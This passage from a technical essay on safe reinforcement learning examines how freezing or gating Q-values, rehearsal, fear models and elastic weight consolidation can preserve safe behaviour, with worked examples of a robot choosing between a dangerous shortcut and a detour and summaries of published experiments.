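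Dangerous states are often rare, so even a good classifier can fall below that level. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly marking 5% of the others. It marks 95 dangerous states and 495 harmless ones, so only 16% of the states it marks are dangerous. Saunders and colleagues accepted many false alarms to miss as little as possible. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

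A shield has to screen each action before the agent takes it, but a designer who uses update blocking can check the marks before blocking any updates. At 0.8 seconds per mark, a person could check all 590 in eight minutes.

### When a value is ready to freeze

A frozen value keeps any error it has, so the designer should wait to freeze a marked state until the safe action's estimated value is clearly higher than those of the other actions, the estimates have settled and the behaviour has passed a test.

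The action gap is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the next best. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) points out that when this gap is small, a slight error in the Q-values can make the wrong action look best. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that the greedy choice is correct whenever every estimate is within half the true gap of its correct value. At B the gap is 9, so errors of up to 4.5 are harmless. The designer knows only the estimated gap, and should check that it is more than twice the likely error in either estimate.

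The shortcut's estimate keeps fluctuating. If the robot keeps taking the shortcut with α = 0.5, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) at any given moment that its last six crossings were all lucky, and six lucky crossings in a row are enough to put the estimate above 8. A designer who froze the latest estimate at a random moment would therefore be more likely than not to lock in the dangerous shortcut, even though the estimate is correct on average.

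Averaging many rewards solves this, but the shortcut's reward has a standard deviation of 33, so bringing two standard errors down to 4.5 takes about 215 crossings, with some 21 accidents. That is hardly acceptable outside a simulator. But if a rule has already labelled the shortcut unsafe, its estimate only has to be well below the detour's. The designer can then concentrate on the detour's estimate, since the robot can sample the detour without accidents.

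An estimate may stop changing only because the agent has stopped visiting the state, so the designer should also count samples. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Delayed Q-learning, which collects a fixed number of samples of an action before it considers changing the Q-value. The algorithm also keeps a flag for each state-action pair that determines whether updates are allowed. It was designed for efficient learning, not safety, but a designer could use the same kind of flag to freeze a value.

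The final condition is that several saved copies of the agent pass the test with learning off in every protected state. Anisimov and colleagues use a similar check, in which the algorithm stops without producing a certified region if the original policy fails their safety test. The designer should also test whether the supposedly safe action is safe. If the robot takes the detour 300 times without an accident, the designer can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 1%.

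The agent should keep updating its values for any state that fails one of these checks, with a shield in place if mistakes there are too harmful. For each value that passes, the designer should record the number of samples, the gap and the test results, because any later decision to unfreeze it will depend on whether that evidence still holds.

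## Blocking updates in a table of values

Once a state has passed these checks, the designer can freeze its values. In a table this takes very little code, but the effect on other entries needs more thought because other states keep learning from the frozen values.

### The update step

The designer stores a flag next to each Q-value, marking it as free, gated or frozen. After every move, the program does the following:

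1. Observe the transition: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Look up the flag for (s,a). If the entry is frozen, write the transition to a log, leave Q(s,a) as it is and go on to the next move.
3. Otherwise, compute the error r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a). Read the Q-values of s′ as usual, even if they are frozen.
4. If the entry is free, apply the ordinary update. If it is gated, apply only as much of the update as the gate allows.

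The program must still read the frozen values in step 3. If it also skipped every update whose next state was protected, the robot could never learn the value of the roads leading to B.

Suppose B's entries are frozen at 8 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the target at junction A, one unrewarded move before B, is always 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. With α = 0.5 and a starting value of zero, the estimate at A rises to 3.6, 5.4 and 6.3 over the first three trips, and after ten it is within 0.01 of 7.2. Lucky crossings of the shortcut and accidents no longer affect it.

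The check on the flag belongs in the function that writes to the table, not in the loop that moves the robot, because some agents also write to the table at other times. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) builds on Dyna-Q, an algorithm that also learns from moves it simulates with a model of the environment. If only the loop checked the flag, a simulated crossing of the shortcut would still overwrite the frozen entry.

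### Where the other values settle

When every action in a state is frozen, the only value from that state that affects the rest of the table is its highest Q-value, which never changes. Learning elsewhere therefore proceeds as if reaching the state ended the trip with a fixed reward. If both roads from B are frozen, for example, that reward is 8.

*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues, 2013) uses the same kind of problem to plan a robot's route through a maze one room at a time. It attaches a fixed reward to each state just outside a room, sends the robot from there to a final state where nothing more happens, and solves the room on its own. The solution is the best behaviour for that room if the exit rewards are right.

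With B frozen, the other Q-values settle at the solution of this altered problem instead of the original one. There is only one such solution. Suppose two tables agree on the frozen entries and differ by at most 10 elsewhere, and each unfrozen entry in both is replaced with its expected target. The rewards are the same in both, and γ = 0.9 multiplies any difference in the next state's value, so the tables now differ by at most 9. Another round reduces this to at most 8.1, and the difference keeps shrinking towards zero.

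In practice, Q-learning updates one entry at a time from random samples. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, proves that it still converges for problems that shrink differences in this way, provided that the program never stops updating any entry. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do if α is 1/n at the nth update. With a constant α, the estimates keep fluctuating around the solution. The proof still holds with frozen entries, because replacing an 8 with an 8 counts as an update. In problems without discounting, Tsitsiklis treats the state that ends a trip in much the same way, keeping its Q-values at zero.

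*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that people sometimes interrupt, and uses the term "infinite exploration" for the requirement to keep trying every action in every state. In the altered problem, this requirement applies only to the unprotected entries, so the robot doesn't have to keep crossing the shortcut for the estimate at A to become accurate. If it stops crossing, places beyond the shortcut may keep inaccurate values, but those errors cannot pass back through B.

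Tsitsiklis's proof holds when the program uses past experience to choose which entries to update, as long as the choice does not depend on the random outcome of the move it is about to learn from. A flag for a state and an action meets this condition, because both are determined before the reward arrives. A gate that accepts or rejects an update according to whether the reward was good violates it and can make the estimates converge to the wrong values.

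### How far a frozen error spreads

If a frozen value is wrong, it also distorts the values of the states that lead to it. The distortion fades with distance:

|V_frozen(s) − V*(s)| ≤ γ^d ε

V*(s) is the true value of the best action in state s. V_frozen(s) is the value of s in the altered problem. ε is the largest error in the value of any frozen state, not the exploration rate. d is the fewest moves the agent needs to get from s to a frozen state.

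No published theorem appears to give this bound for frozen Q-values, but it follows from the definitions. Under any policy followed from s to the first frozen state, the rewards along the way are the same in the original and altered problems, and only the value on arrival differs, by at most ε. The agent needs at least d moves to get there, so discounting reduces the difference to at most γ^d ε. This holds for every policy, so the optimal values of s in the two problems also differ by at most γ^d ε.

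Suppose the detour improves and is now worth 12, while its entry stays frozen at 8. The error at B is 4. A should be worth 10.8 but stays at 7.2, an error of 3.6, which is the most the bound allows. Ten moves from B, the error is at most 1.4. Errors spread much further when the discount factor is closer to 1. An error shrinks to a tenth of its size in 22 moves if γ = 0.9, but takes about 230 moves if γ = 0.99, the value Jin and colleagues used.

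The bound limits the error in the estimates, but not the harm from following a bad frozen action. Suppose a rockfall makes the detour give a reward of −100 every time. The shortcut, at −1, is now the better road, so the error at B is 9 and the bound allows an error of 8.1 at A. The estimate at A is 7.2 and should be −0.9, so it is wrong by 8.1. But the robot still takes the detour and gets −100, which is worth −90 at A and is therefore 89.1 worse than the best it could do. The bound does not cover this loss because it compares the estimate with the best achievable value, and neither is the value of the reward the robot collects.

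A wrong value can also lead to bad choices elsewhere, even if the frozen action is still the best one at B. Suppose a bypass from A avoids B and is worth 7.5. If the detour improves to 12, the road through B is worth 10.8, but the table still lists it at 7.2, so the robot takes the bypass and loses 3.3 on every trip.

Hauskrecht and colleagues prove a limit on losses of this kind. If every exit reward is within ε of the true value, the policy they assemble from the separate rooms loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the limit is 18ε. It is so much larger than ε because the robot may make a slightly wrong choice in one room after another. If the robot needs at least ten moves to cross each room, the limit falls to about 1.07ε. But the theorem applies only if the behaviour in every room is the best response to nearly correct exit rewards, so it doesn't cover a frozen action that has become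 dangerous.

An error in one entry does not affect other states as long as a better action in the same state has the correct value. The shortcut's true value could rise from −1 to 7 without affecting A, because the detour's 8 would still be the highest value at B. Overestimating an unsafe action is a bigger problem. In the FrozenLake experiments in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, where the entries for unsafe moves stayed at zero, ordinary Q-learning overestimated the values near the holes and made them too uniform.

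An untouched zero can also spread. If it sits beside a best safe action worth −5, the state one move earlier gets a value of 0 instead of −4.5. The method proposed in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* replaces the maximum in the target with a softened one:

λ ln Σ π(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′,a′)/λ)

Here π is the probability that a safe, partly random policy would choose each action, with a small amount added so that it is never zero. The parameter λ sets how strongly the target favours that policy. If the unsafe action has a probability of 1% and λ = 1, the softened maximum is −4.09, and the earlier state gets a value of −3.7. A designer who has already marked the unsafe action can avoid the error altogether by leaving that action out of the maximum.

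### Comparing the gates

A full freeze at B also stops the robot from learning about the detour, although the lucky crossings corrupted only the shortcut's entry. Narrower gates let some of that learning continue. Each case in the table starts with the shortcut at −1 and the detour at 8, and α is 0.5 unless the first column gives another rate.

| Gate at B | Shortcut's value after three lucky crossings | Long-run average estimate for a detour that pays 7 or 9 equally often | Accidents before the robot leaves a detour that now always pays −100 |
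|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.625 | 8 | 1 |
| Full freeze | −1 | 8 | It never leaves |
| Learning rate of 0.05 for both roads | 0.57 | 8 | 2 |
| Shortcut frozen, detour free | −1 | 8 | 1 |
| Downward updates only, both roads | −1 | 7 | 1 |
| Rate of 0.05 upwards and 0.5 downwards, both roads | 0.57 | 7.18 | 1 |

Lowering the learning rate only delays overwriting. At a rate of 0.05, the shortcut's estimate passes 8 after 34 lucky crossings in a row, a run with about a 3% chance. If a crew repairs the shortcut, the robot still needs 34 crossings for the estimate to pass 8, which takes about 680 visits if it explores the shortcut on one visit in twenty. However, a lower rate leaves the long-run averages at B unchanged, whereas a freeze can leave A with a permanently wrong value.

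Freezing only the unsafe action does well in all three columns. B's value then follows the detour's, so B is no longer a fixed exit and A keeps learning from it. This method is vulnerable to a rare accident on the detour. One reward of −100 takes the detour's estimate from 8 to −46, below the shortcut's frozen −1, and the shortcut becomes the greedy choice. The robot must then explore the detour three times before the detour's estimate rises above −1 again. With one exploratory choice in twenty, this takes about sixty visits. The robot uses the shortcut on 57 of them and has five or six accidents.

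The designer could prevent this by freezing the shortcut's value at −101, lower than any return the detour can give. The entry would then be a rule that the robot must always prefer the detour, even when the detour has become deadly, rather than an estimate of the shortcut's value.

### Why downward-only updates are biased

A gate that accepts only negative errors lets the agent learn about new dangers without forgetting old ones, but it can also make the agent undervalue a safe road. Suppose the detour gives a reward of 7 or 9 with equal probability, so that 8 is the correct value. The first 7 lowers the estimate from 8 to 7.5. The gate rejects every 9, because a 9 would raise the estimate. The next 7 lowers it to 7.25, and after ten 7s it is within 0.001 of 7. The estimate at A falls as a result, from 7.2 to 6.3.

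In general, the estimate falls towards the worst reward an action can give, however rare that reward is. If the detour has an accident once in 10,000 trips, its estimate will eventually approach −100, and so will the shortcut's. The gate would then erase the difference that made the robot choose the safer road. Applying the gate only to the shortcut avoids this, because the shortcut's estimate can fall while the detour's stays near 8.

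The opposite gate comes from work on agents that learn to cooperate. A teammate's action may cause a poor reward, so an agent that lowers its estimate after every poor reward may give up on a good action. *Distributed Q-learning* therefore updates its values only when the error is positive. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes hysteretic Q-learning as a milder version, with a higher learning rate for positive errors than for negative ones. Swapping the two rates gives the gate in the last row of the table.

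Where an action gives a high reward h with probability p and a low reward l otherwise, the average estimate under two learning rates can be worked out exactly:

average = [p·u·h + (1 − p)·w·l] / [p·u + (1 − p)·w]

where u is the rate for upward updates and w the rate for downward ones. If u and w are equal, the formula gives the ordinary average. With u = 0.05 and w = 0.5, the shortcut's estimate averages −47.9 instead of −1, and the detour's averages 7.18 instead of 8. Both are too low, but the gap between them has grown from 9 to 55.

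If the rates are swapped, as in hysteretic Q-learning, the shortcut's estimate averages 8.79, above the detour's correct value of 8. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that hysteretic learners tend towards poor policies when random rewards are misleading. The same paper describes leniency, a gate that accepts negative updates with a probability that depends on a temperature stored for each situation and action. A safety version would accept a random 5% of positive updates. On average this has the same effect as making u twenty times smaller, but each accepted update moves the estimate by the full amount.

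### Averaging before lowering a value

Delayed Q-learning, which keeps a flag for each state-action pair, also moves its estimates only downwards, but it avoids most of the bias by waiting for a batch of samples. In *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl and Li, 2006), the program collects m targets for a state-action pair and averages them. If the average is at least 2ε₁ below the current estimate, where ε₁ is a small margin, the new estimate is the average plus ε₁. Otherwise the estimate stays the same. If no other Q-value has changed since the previous attempt either, the program switches the pair's flag off and stops collecting samples for it until another Q-value changes.

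For the detour that pays 7 or 9, the average of 100 rewards has a standard error of 0.1. With ε₁ = 0.25, the program lowers the estimate only if the average is 7.5 or less. This happens by chance in fewer than one batch in a million, so the estimate stays at 8. If the detour starts paying 6 every time, the estimate drops to 6.25 after 100 trips.

A hundred trips is too long to wait if the detour has become deadly, so the designer would need a separate rule that responds to accidents at once. The starting values are also unsuitable for dangerous tasks. Strehl and Li set every Q-value to the highest total the agent could earn, so that it keeps trying actions until experience lowers their values. That encourages efficient exploration, but it would also send the robot down the shortcut.

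### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have frozen Q-values in chosen safety-critical states and measured whether the agent stayed safe. Two studies come close, one using a table of values and the other using a simple function of the state.

Jin and colleagues trained a Dyna-Q agent to cross a small grid, then placed obstacles across the path it had learned. When a shield finds that the agent's plan is unsafe within the next N steps, their program makes a temporary copy of the nearby part of the Q-table. It uses simulated moves to relearn the values of squares up to N steps away. The squares one step further out keep their old values and act like exits from this area.

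With N = 0, only the value of the agent's own square could change, and the agent was still looping after 30 steps, probably because the old values of the neighbouring squares still led it towards the blocked path. With N = 1, it found a way round. Averaged over several starting squares, its routes were 6.2% longer than the shortest possible with N = 1 and 4.6% longer with N = 2. Jin and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to random exploratory moves. The wider region raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

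These results fit the idea that outdated frozen values do less harm when they are further away. The results can't show whether freezing preserves safe behaviour, because the shield prevented collisions throughout.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested freezing as a way to make learning more efficient rather than safer. Its agent learns from the total reward that follows an action. If the agent later acts differently in the states that follow, the recorded total no longer matches what the action would earn. Some earlier algorithms solve this by returning to the same state in a simulator and collecting new totals. Frozen Policy Iteration instead waits until the data are good enough to estimate the value of every action in a state, then calculates that state's Q-values using only the data collected up to that point. The agent's choice in that state never changes again,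 so the older totals remain valid.

The method was tested on two balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, with five runs of each. The agent learned better with freezing than an otherwise identical agent that kept using all the data. To save memory, the program stored only the 20 most recent versions of the statistics it needed at each step, so it only approximated the freezing rule. Even so, the result is evidence that freezing some states can help an agent learn in the others by giving it a steady target.

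The method would need changes before a designer could use it for safety. It freezes a state only when the data cover every action, which would usually mean trying unsafe actions or very similar ones. Its proof also requires each action to lead to a predictable next state, although rewards and starting positions can be random. The method's estimates don't come from a table, but Ke and colleagues can still hold one state fixed by recalculating its values from the old data. The usual way of training a neural network does not do this.

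## Holding safe behaviour in a neural network

In a table, a frozen entry stays at −1 because updates to other entries don't change it. A neural network computes every Q-value from the same parameters, so if you skip the updates for one state, updates for other states can still change its value. Skipping a state's updates can even make the agent lose its safe behaviour sooner.

### Losing the safe choice at B without going there

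Two parameters are enough to show the problem. Suppose the robot estimates the value of taking the shortcut at any junction as

Q = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are features, numbers that describe the junction, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that the robot learns. The first feature is 1 at every junction with a shortcut. The second is 1 only if the shortcut runs beside a steep drop. Junction B has features (1, 1), so with w = (2, −3) its shortcut has the correct value of −1. At another junction, N, the shortcut is harmless. N has features (1, 0) and an estimate of 2, but its shortcut is really worth 12.

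The robot now trains at N with α = 0.5. Each update changes a weight by α times the error times that weight's feature. The second feature is 0 at N, so only w₁ changes. The first error is 10, which raises w₁ from 2 to 7 and B's estimate from −1 to 4. Three more updates bring B's estimate to 6.5, 7.75 and 8.375. The detour has its own weights, so its estimate is still 8. The greedy choice at B is therefore now the shortcut, although the robot has not been near B.

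Telling the program to discard every sample from B would have given exactly the same result, and the block would then make it permanent. Further training at N brings B's estimate to 9, and when the robot has an accident on the shortcut, the program discards that sample too.

The two weights can represent both junctions correctly. With w = (12, −13), N's shortcut is worth 12 and B's is worth −1. Training at N alone never finds this solution because it never changes w₂. Training at both junctions does. In the last two columns of this table, the robot follows each update at N with one at B, using −1 as the target:

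| Updates at N | N's estimate, B skipped | B's estimate, B skipped | N's estimate, B included | B's highest estimate, B included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 6.38 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 10.75 | 7.75 | 7.78 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 11.38 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 1.11 |

Each update at B returns its estimate to −1, and the disturbance from N shrinks every time. The price is slower learning at N.

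The same thing happens in a large network. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* shows that, for a small update at one state, the change in another state's Q-value is approximately

α × error × ∇Q(other state) · ∇Q(updated state)

The last part is the dot product of the two gradients. It is large when the same parameters affect both values in the same direction. For B and N it is 1, so B's estimate rises by as much as N's.

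This leakage can get worse as training goes on. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that as an agent learns a sequence of tasks, its gradients for different inputs become more alike, so each update changes more of its outputs for other inputs (*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, 2025). A network that kept its safe behaviour through one change of task may therefore lose it after several.

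### Rehearsing dangerous cases

Rehearsal means continuing to train on stored examples of old situations. The designer keeps a separate buffer of dangerous cases, which new experience can't push out, and adds some of them to every training batch. In the example, one update at B after every three at N is enough, because B's estimate peaks at 7.75, whereas after four updates at N it passes 8. Nobody can calculate in advance how many updates a large network can go between rehearsals, so the designer should track the gap between the safe and unsafe values and rehearse more often if it narrows.

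The target also matters. B has two active features, so with α = 0.5 a single update moves its estimate all the way to the target. If the buffer holds the original rewards, nine in ten targets are 10, and rehearsing a lucky crossing would raise the shortcut's estimate above the detour's. Rehearsing only accidents would set the estimate to −100, which keeps the robot off the shortcut at B but could also make it avoid harmless junctions that look similar. Storing the settled average of −1 as the target avoids both problems.

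Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, tried a different kind of rehearsal. Their simulated car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, which they attributed to forgetting. They stored the starting state of each episode that ended in a negative reward, and began some later episodes from those states. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not rise. Average reward is a weak test of safety, since caution can lose as much reward as it saves. The method also requires a simulator, because a designer can't restart a real car on its way to a crash.

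### Using a frozen copy as the reference

A frozen copy of the network can supply the rehearsal targets. The designer saves the copy once the network has passed the safety tests and never updates it. The working network keeps learning, but its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, includes a penalty for outputs that differ from the copy's in stored states. This requires only a stored observation of B, so the robot doesn't have to cross the shortcut again and the rehearsal doesn't depend on luck.

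Wołczyk and colleagues use this method with agents that give each action a probability. They call it behavioural cloning, and its penalty is

average over stored states of D_KL(π*(s) ‖ π(s))

where π* is the frozen policy and π is the current one. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are equal.

Kickstarting uses the same penalty as behavioural cloning but applies it in the states that the current agent visits. This matters for safety because a well-trained agent rarely visits the states where it most needs the penalty. In NetHack, a dungeon game, kickstarting did best overall and raised the score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000. But it struggled to preserve the agent's skill at a puzzle deeper in the dungeon, because the agent did not reach the puzzle early in training. Behavioural cloning kept training the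 agent on the puzzle using stored games. In the robot-arm tasks, the arm had to learn the early stages without forgetting the later ones. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time. Kickstarting failed completely because it also made the arm imitate the frozen policy in the early stages, where that policy had always performed badly.

None of these experiments measured accidents, but their results suggest that stored dangerous states work better than those the agent happens to meet. They also show the main risk of a frozen copy, which is that the agent imitates its mistakes. The designer should therefore store only states where the copy has passed the tests.

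*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* proposes a related penalty, CHAIN, which compares the network with a recent version of itself. During each update, it discourages changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of data that the update is not meant to affect. Tang and colleagues adapted it to sequences of tasks and tested it in 24 environments, where it outperformed related methods in most cases. A designer could fill the second batch with protected states, though both papers are about better learning, not safety. A fixed copy of the network would still be a better reference than a recent version, because small changes add up. If the gap at B shrank by 0.01 per update, it would fall from 9 to zero in 900 updates.

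### A second network that remembers danger

Lipton and colleagues leave the Q-network free to change and store the memory of danger in their fear model. This second network has its own parameters, so training the Q-network can't overwrite it, and its balanced training data keep it from forgetting catastrophes as they become rare. After each move, the program subtracts the model's prediction from the learning target:

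y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's prediction for the next state, and λ is the size of the penalty. If the move ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues print the formula containing F(s′) without γ, although their ordinary target includes it. They also raised λ gradually from zero, which made training more stable when the penalty was large.

Suppose the fear model gives the shortcut a score of 0.1 and λ = 40. Each crossing without an accident then counts as 6 instead of 10, so no number of them can raise the shortcut's estimate above the detour's 8. Training at N can still raise it above 8, but the robot's next crossing brings it back to 6 or lower, whether or not there is an accident. The fear model therefore corrects drift in the Q-values rather than preventing it, and does so as soon as the agent returns to danger, usually before an accident.

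Their bound on the average reward lost by using this penalty, λε, has a short proof. The best policy for the original task is in the danger zone with probability ε, so the penalty lowers its average reward by at most λε. The best policy for the penalised task must do at least as well on the penalised reward, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score. Its average reward on the original task is therefore at most λε below that of the best policy for that task.

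The bound assumes that the fear model is accurate and that the agent finds the best policy for the penalised task. It limits how much reward the agent loses but not how many catastrophes occur. A second theorem covers imperfect fear models and shows that the extra loss shrinks as the number of training examples grows. But its proof contains a constant of 3,200, so with a penalty of ordinary size the theorem guarantees nothing useful without thousands of examples for each unit of the model's complexity.

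The experiments gave mixed results. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, agents with a fear model lost fewer lives and scored more than an ordinary DQN. In Seaquest, they scored more but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted catastrophes in exchange for points. The penalty for a catastrophe was only 0.5 in the Atari games, compared with 40 in Adventure Seeker.

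### Elastic weight consolidation

If the designer can't keep old data, the remaining option is to protect the parameters themselves. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes important parameters harder to change. It works in three steps:

1. Train the agent on the old task and save its parameters, θ*.
2. Run the saved policy and record its states and actions. For each parameter, calculate how strongly a small change would affect the log-probability of each recorded action, square the result and average it over the samples. This average is the parameter's importance, F.
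3. Continue training with a penalty for moving important parameters away from their saved values:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, and λ now sets the strength of the protection. Each parameter behaves as if a spring held it to its saved value, and the spring is stiffer for more important parameters.

New training can still move the protected weights if it pushes hard enough against the penalty. In the two-junction example, both weights affect B's value equally, so each has an importance of 1. Training at N with the penalty brings w₁ to (12 + 2λ)/(1 + λ) and leaves w₂ at −3. With λ = 1, w₁ settles at 7. B's estimate is then 4, so the robot still takes the detour there, but N's estimate is 7 instead of 12. With λ = 0.1, w₁ settles at about 11.1, B's estimate is 8.1 and the robot takes the dangerous shortcut.

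If N's shortcut is worth 12, any λ above 1/9 keeps the robot safe at B. If it is worth 30, λ must be above 2.1, and with λ = 1 B's estimate would be 13. For any fixed λ, a large enough reward elsewhere makes the robot unsafe at B, so a designer who tunes λ on today's rewards can't rely on it after those rewards change.

EWC also misses the exact solution, w = (12, −13). Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves B's value unchanged, but EWC penalises each change separately. Tracking how pairs of weights act together would solve this, but a network with a million parameters has about half a trillion pairs, so in practice designers use one importance value per parameter.

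The importance scores have two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, they are averages over the recorded states, so if only one sample in a thousand comes from B, a parameter that matters only at B gets a thousandth of the importance it would get if every sample did. The designer should therefore calculate the scores from the protected states rather than from ordinary driving. Second, the scores are low where the policy is confident. If a policy chooses between two actions and gives one a probability of p, the average squared effect of changing the score that separates them is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only 0.001 when p = 0.999, so EWC protects a nearly certain choice about 250 times less than an even one. A small change to a nearly certain choice does little harm, but the low importance also allows larger changes.

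In the experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, EWC always did better than ordinary training, but other methods consistently beat it. It still kept the agent's success rate in Room 7 of Montezuma's Revenge close to the original. It also needs no stored examples and less computation per update than rehearsal.

EWC may suit slow changes better. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) gradually varied the mass of simulated robots as the robots learned to walk or run. EWC and synaptic consolidation both earned more reward than methods that reset part of the network to help it adapt, but the study did not measure safety. Synaptic consolidation links the working parameters to a chain of slower copies. Each copy pulls on its neighbours, so a brief change has little effect but a lasting one eventually moves the whole chain. This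 lets the agent adapt when the world has changed, but enough misleading experience can also overwrite every copy.

### Less forgetting without fewer violations

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* tests whether EWC also preserves safety. Coursey and colleagues used three benchmarks:

- In Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity, a simulated two-legged cheetah runs for reward but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.2 metres per second. After every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back.
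- Damaged Ant Velocity does the same with a four-legged robot, which loses two legs at a time and has a speed limit of 2.6 metres per second.
- Safe Continual World is the robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug.

Two new methods build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Safe EWC adds the EWC penalty and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to the importance scores by one plus its cost. This weighting is meant to protect safe behaviour while letting the network forget unsafe behaviour.

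The table lists reward (or success rate for the arm), forgetting and total cost for each method and benchmark. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of what the agent had gained by learning it. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are versions of PPO that adjust the penalty for unsafe behaviour during training.

| Method | Damaged cheetah | Damaged ant | Arm and mug |
|---|---|---|---|
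| PPO | 2,079 / 0.242 / 7,368 | 3,282 / 0.022 / 9,181 | 89% / 0.440 / 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 / 0.242 / 6,423 | 3,645 / 0.008 / 11,062 | 88% / 0.366 / 130,253 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 / 0.221 / 6,294 | 3,740 / 0.006 / 11,209 | 79% / 0.510 / 126,259 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 / 0.180 / 393 | 2,690 / 0.051 / 312 | 14% / 0.070 / 25,014 |
| CPO | 1,536 / 0.588 / 496 | 2,709 / 0.303 / 886 | 85% / 0.560 / 68,818 |
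| PPO-Lag | 1,554 / 0.284 / 831 | 2,676 / 0.001 / 1,010 | 12% / 0.025 / 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 / 0.242 / 577 | 2,689 / 0.013 / 801 | 1% / −0.618 / 18,057 |
| Experience replay | 505 / 0.173 / 667 | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |

Adding EWC to PPO reduced forgetting in the ant from 0.022 to 0.008, but the safety cost rose by a fifth. The arm also forgot less and had a higher safety cost. With only five runs per method and large differences between runs, both increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign in either benchmark that less forgetting made the robot safer. CPO forgot far more than PPO in the ant, yet its safety cost was less than a tenth of PPO's.

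EWC preserves whatever behaviour the agent has learned, safe or unsafe. An agent trained with PPO gets no penalty for speeding, so it learns to run too fast, and EWC helps it retain that behaviour. A designer should therefore save the parameters for EWC only after the policy has passed its safety tests.

Cost-Fisher EWC did not solve this. In the two running tasks, a step above the speed limit has a cost of 1, so it still gets half the weight of a safe step. Even if its weight were zero, EWC would only stop protecting what the network had learned about speeding, and speeding would still earn more reward.

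Safe EWC had the lowest costs in both running tasks, about 95% below PPO's, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from EWC. Coursey and colleagues tested PPO with EWC alone and with both EWC and a cost penalty (Safe EWC), but not with the cost penalty alone. The closest substitutes for that missing test, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID, have no protection against forgetting and still cut costs by roughly 90% in the running tasks. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from penalising unsafe behaviour.

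It also matters where that penalty is applied. In a variant of Safe EWC, Coursey and colleagues added the cost to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Costs in the cheetah task rose from 393 to 6,423, and they suggest that the other terms in the loss may have outweighed the penalty. But the variant's reward, forgetting and cost all match those of PPO with EWC to the last printed digit, so the penalty probably had no effect. A recorded cost doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the gradient.

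### Adapting a real robot arm

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests EWC with and without a safety objective, partly on real hardware. The method first trains a robot arm in a simulator that varies joint stiffness and sensor noise. It then calculates EWC's importance scores there and lets the arm continue learning in the real world, with a penalty for changing important parameters.

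The safety part of the method chooses a direction for each update. If the expected cost is well above its limit, the update only reduces cost. If it is well below, the update only increases reward. In between, the program combines the two, and if the reward gradient g_r and the safety gradient g_c point in conflicting directions, it removes the conflict from each. For the reward gradient, this gives

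g_r − (g_r · g_c / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

This restricts the direction of learning. For the two junctions, the same calculation finds the solution that EWC missed. The gradient at N is (1, 0) and the gradient at B is (1, 1). Removing the part of N's gradient that lies along B's leaves (0.5, −0.5), a direction that raises N's value without changing B's. Following it from (2, −3) leads to (12, −13). In a neural network the gradients change as the parameters move, so this protection is exact only for very small steps. The method also needs the gradient at B, which requires keeping at least one observation from there. Josifovski and colleagues apply the projection to overall reward and cost, so they do not protect individual states in this way.

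In the first task, the arm had to reach four targets without turning either of two joints too far. After training on all four in simulation, it practised them one at a time, with 100 episodes for each. Josifovski and colleagues compared five strategies:

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| No further learning | Reached a joint limit on some targets |
| Reward only | Earned slightly more reward but overshot and hit the joint limits |
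| Reward and EWC | Also overshot and hit the joint limits |
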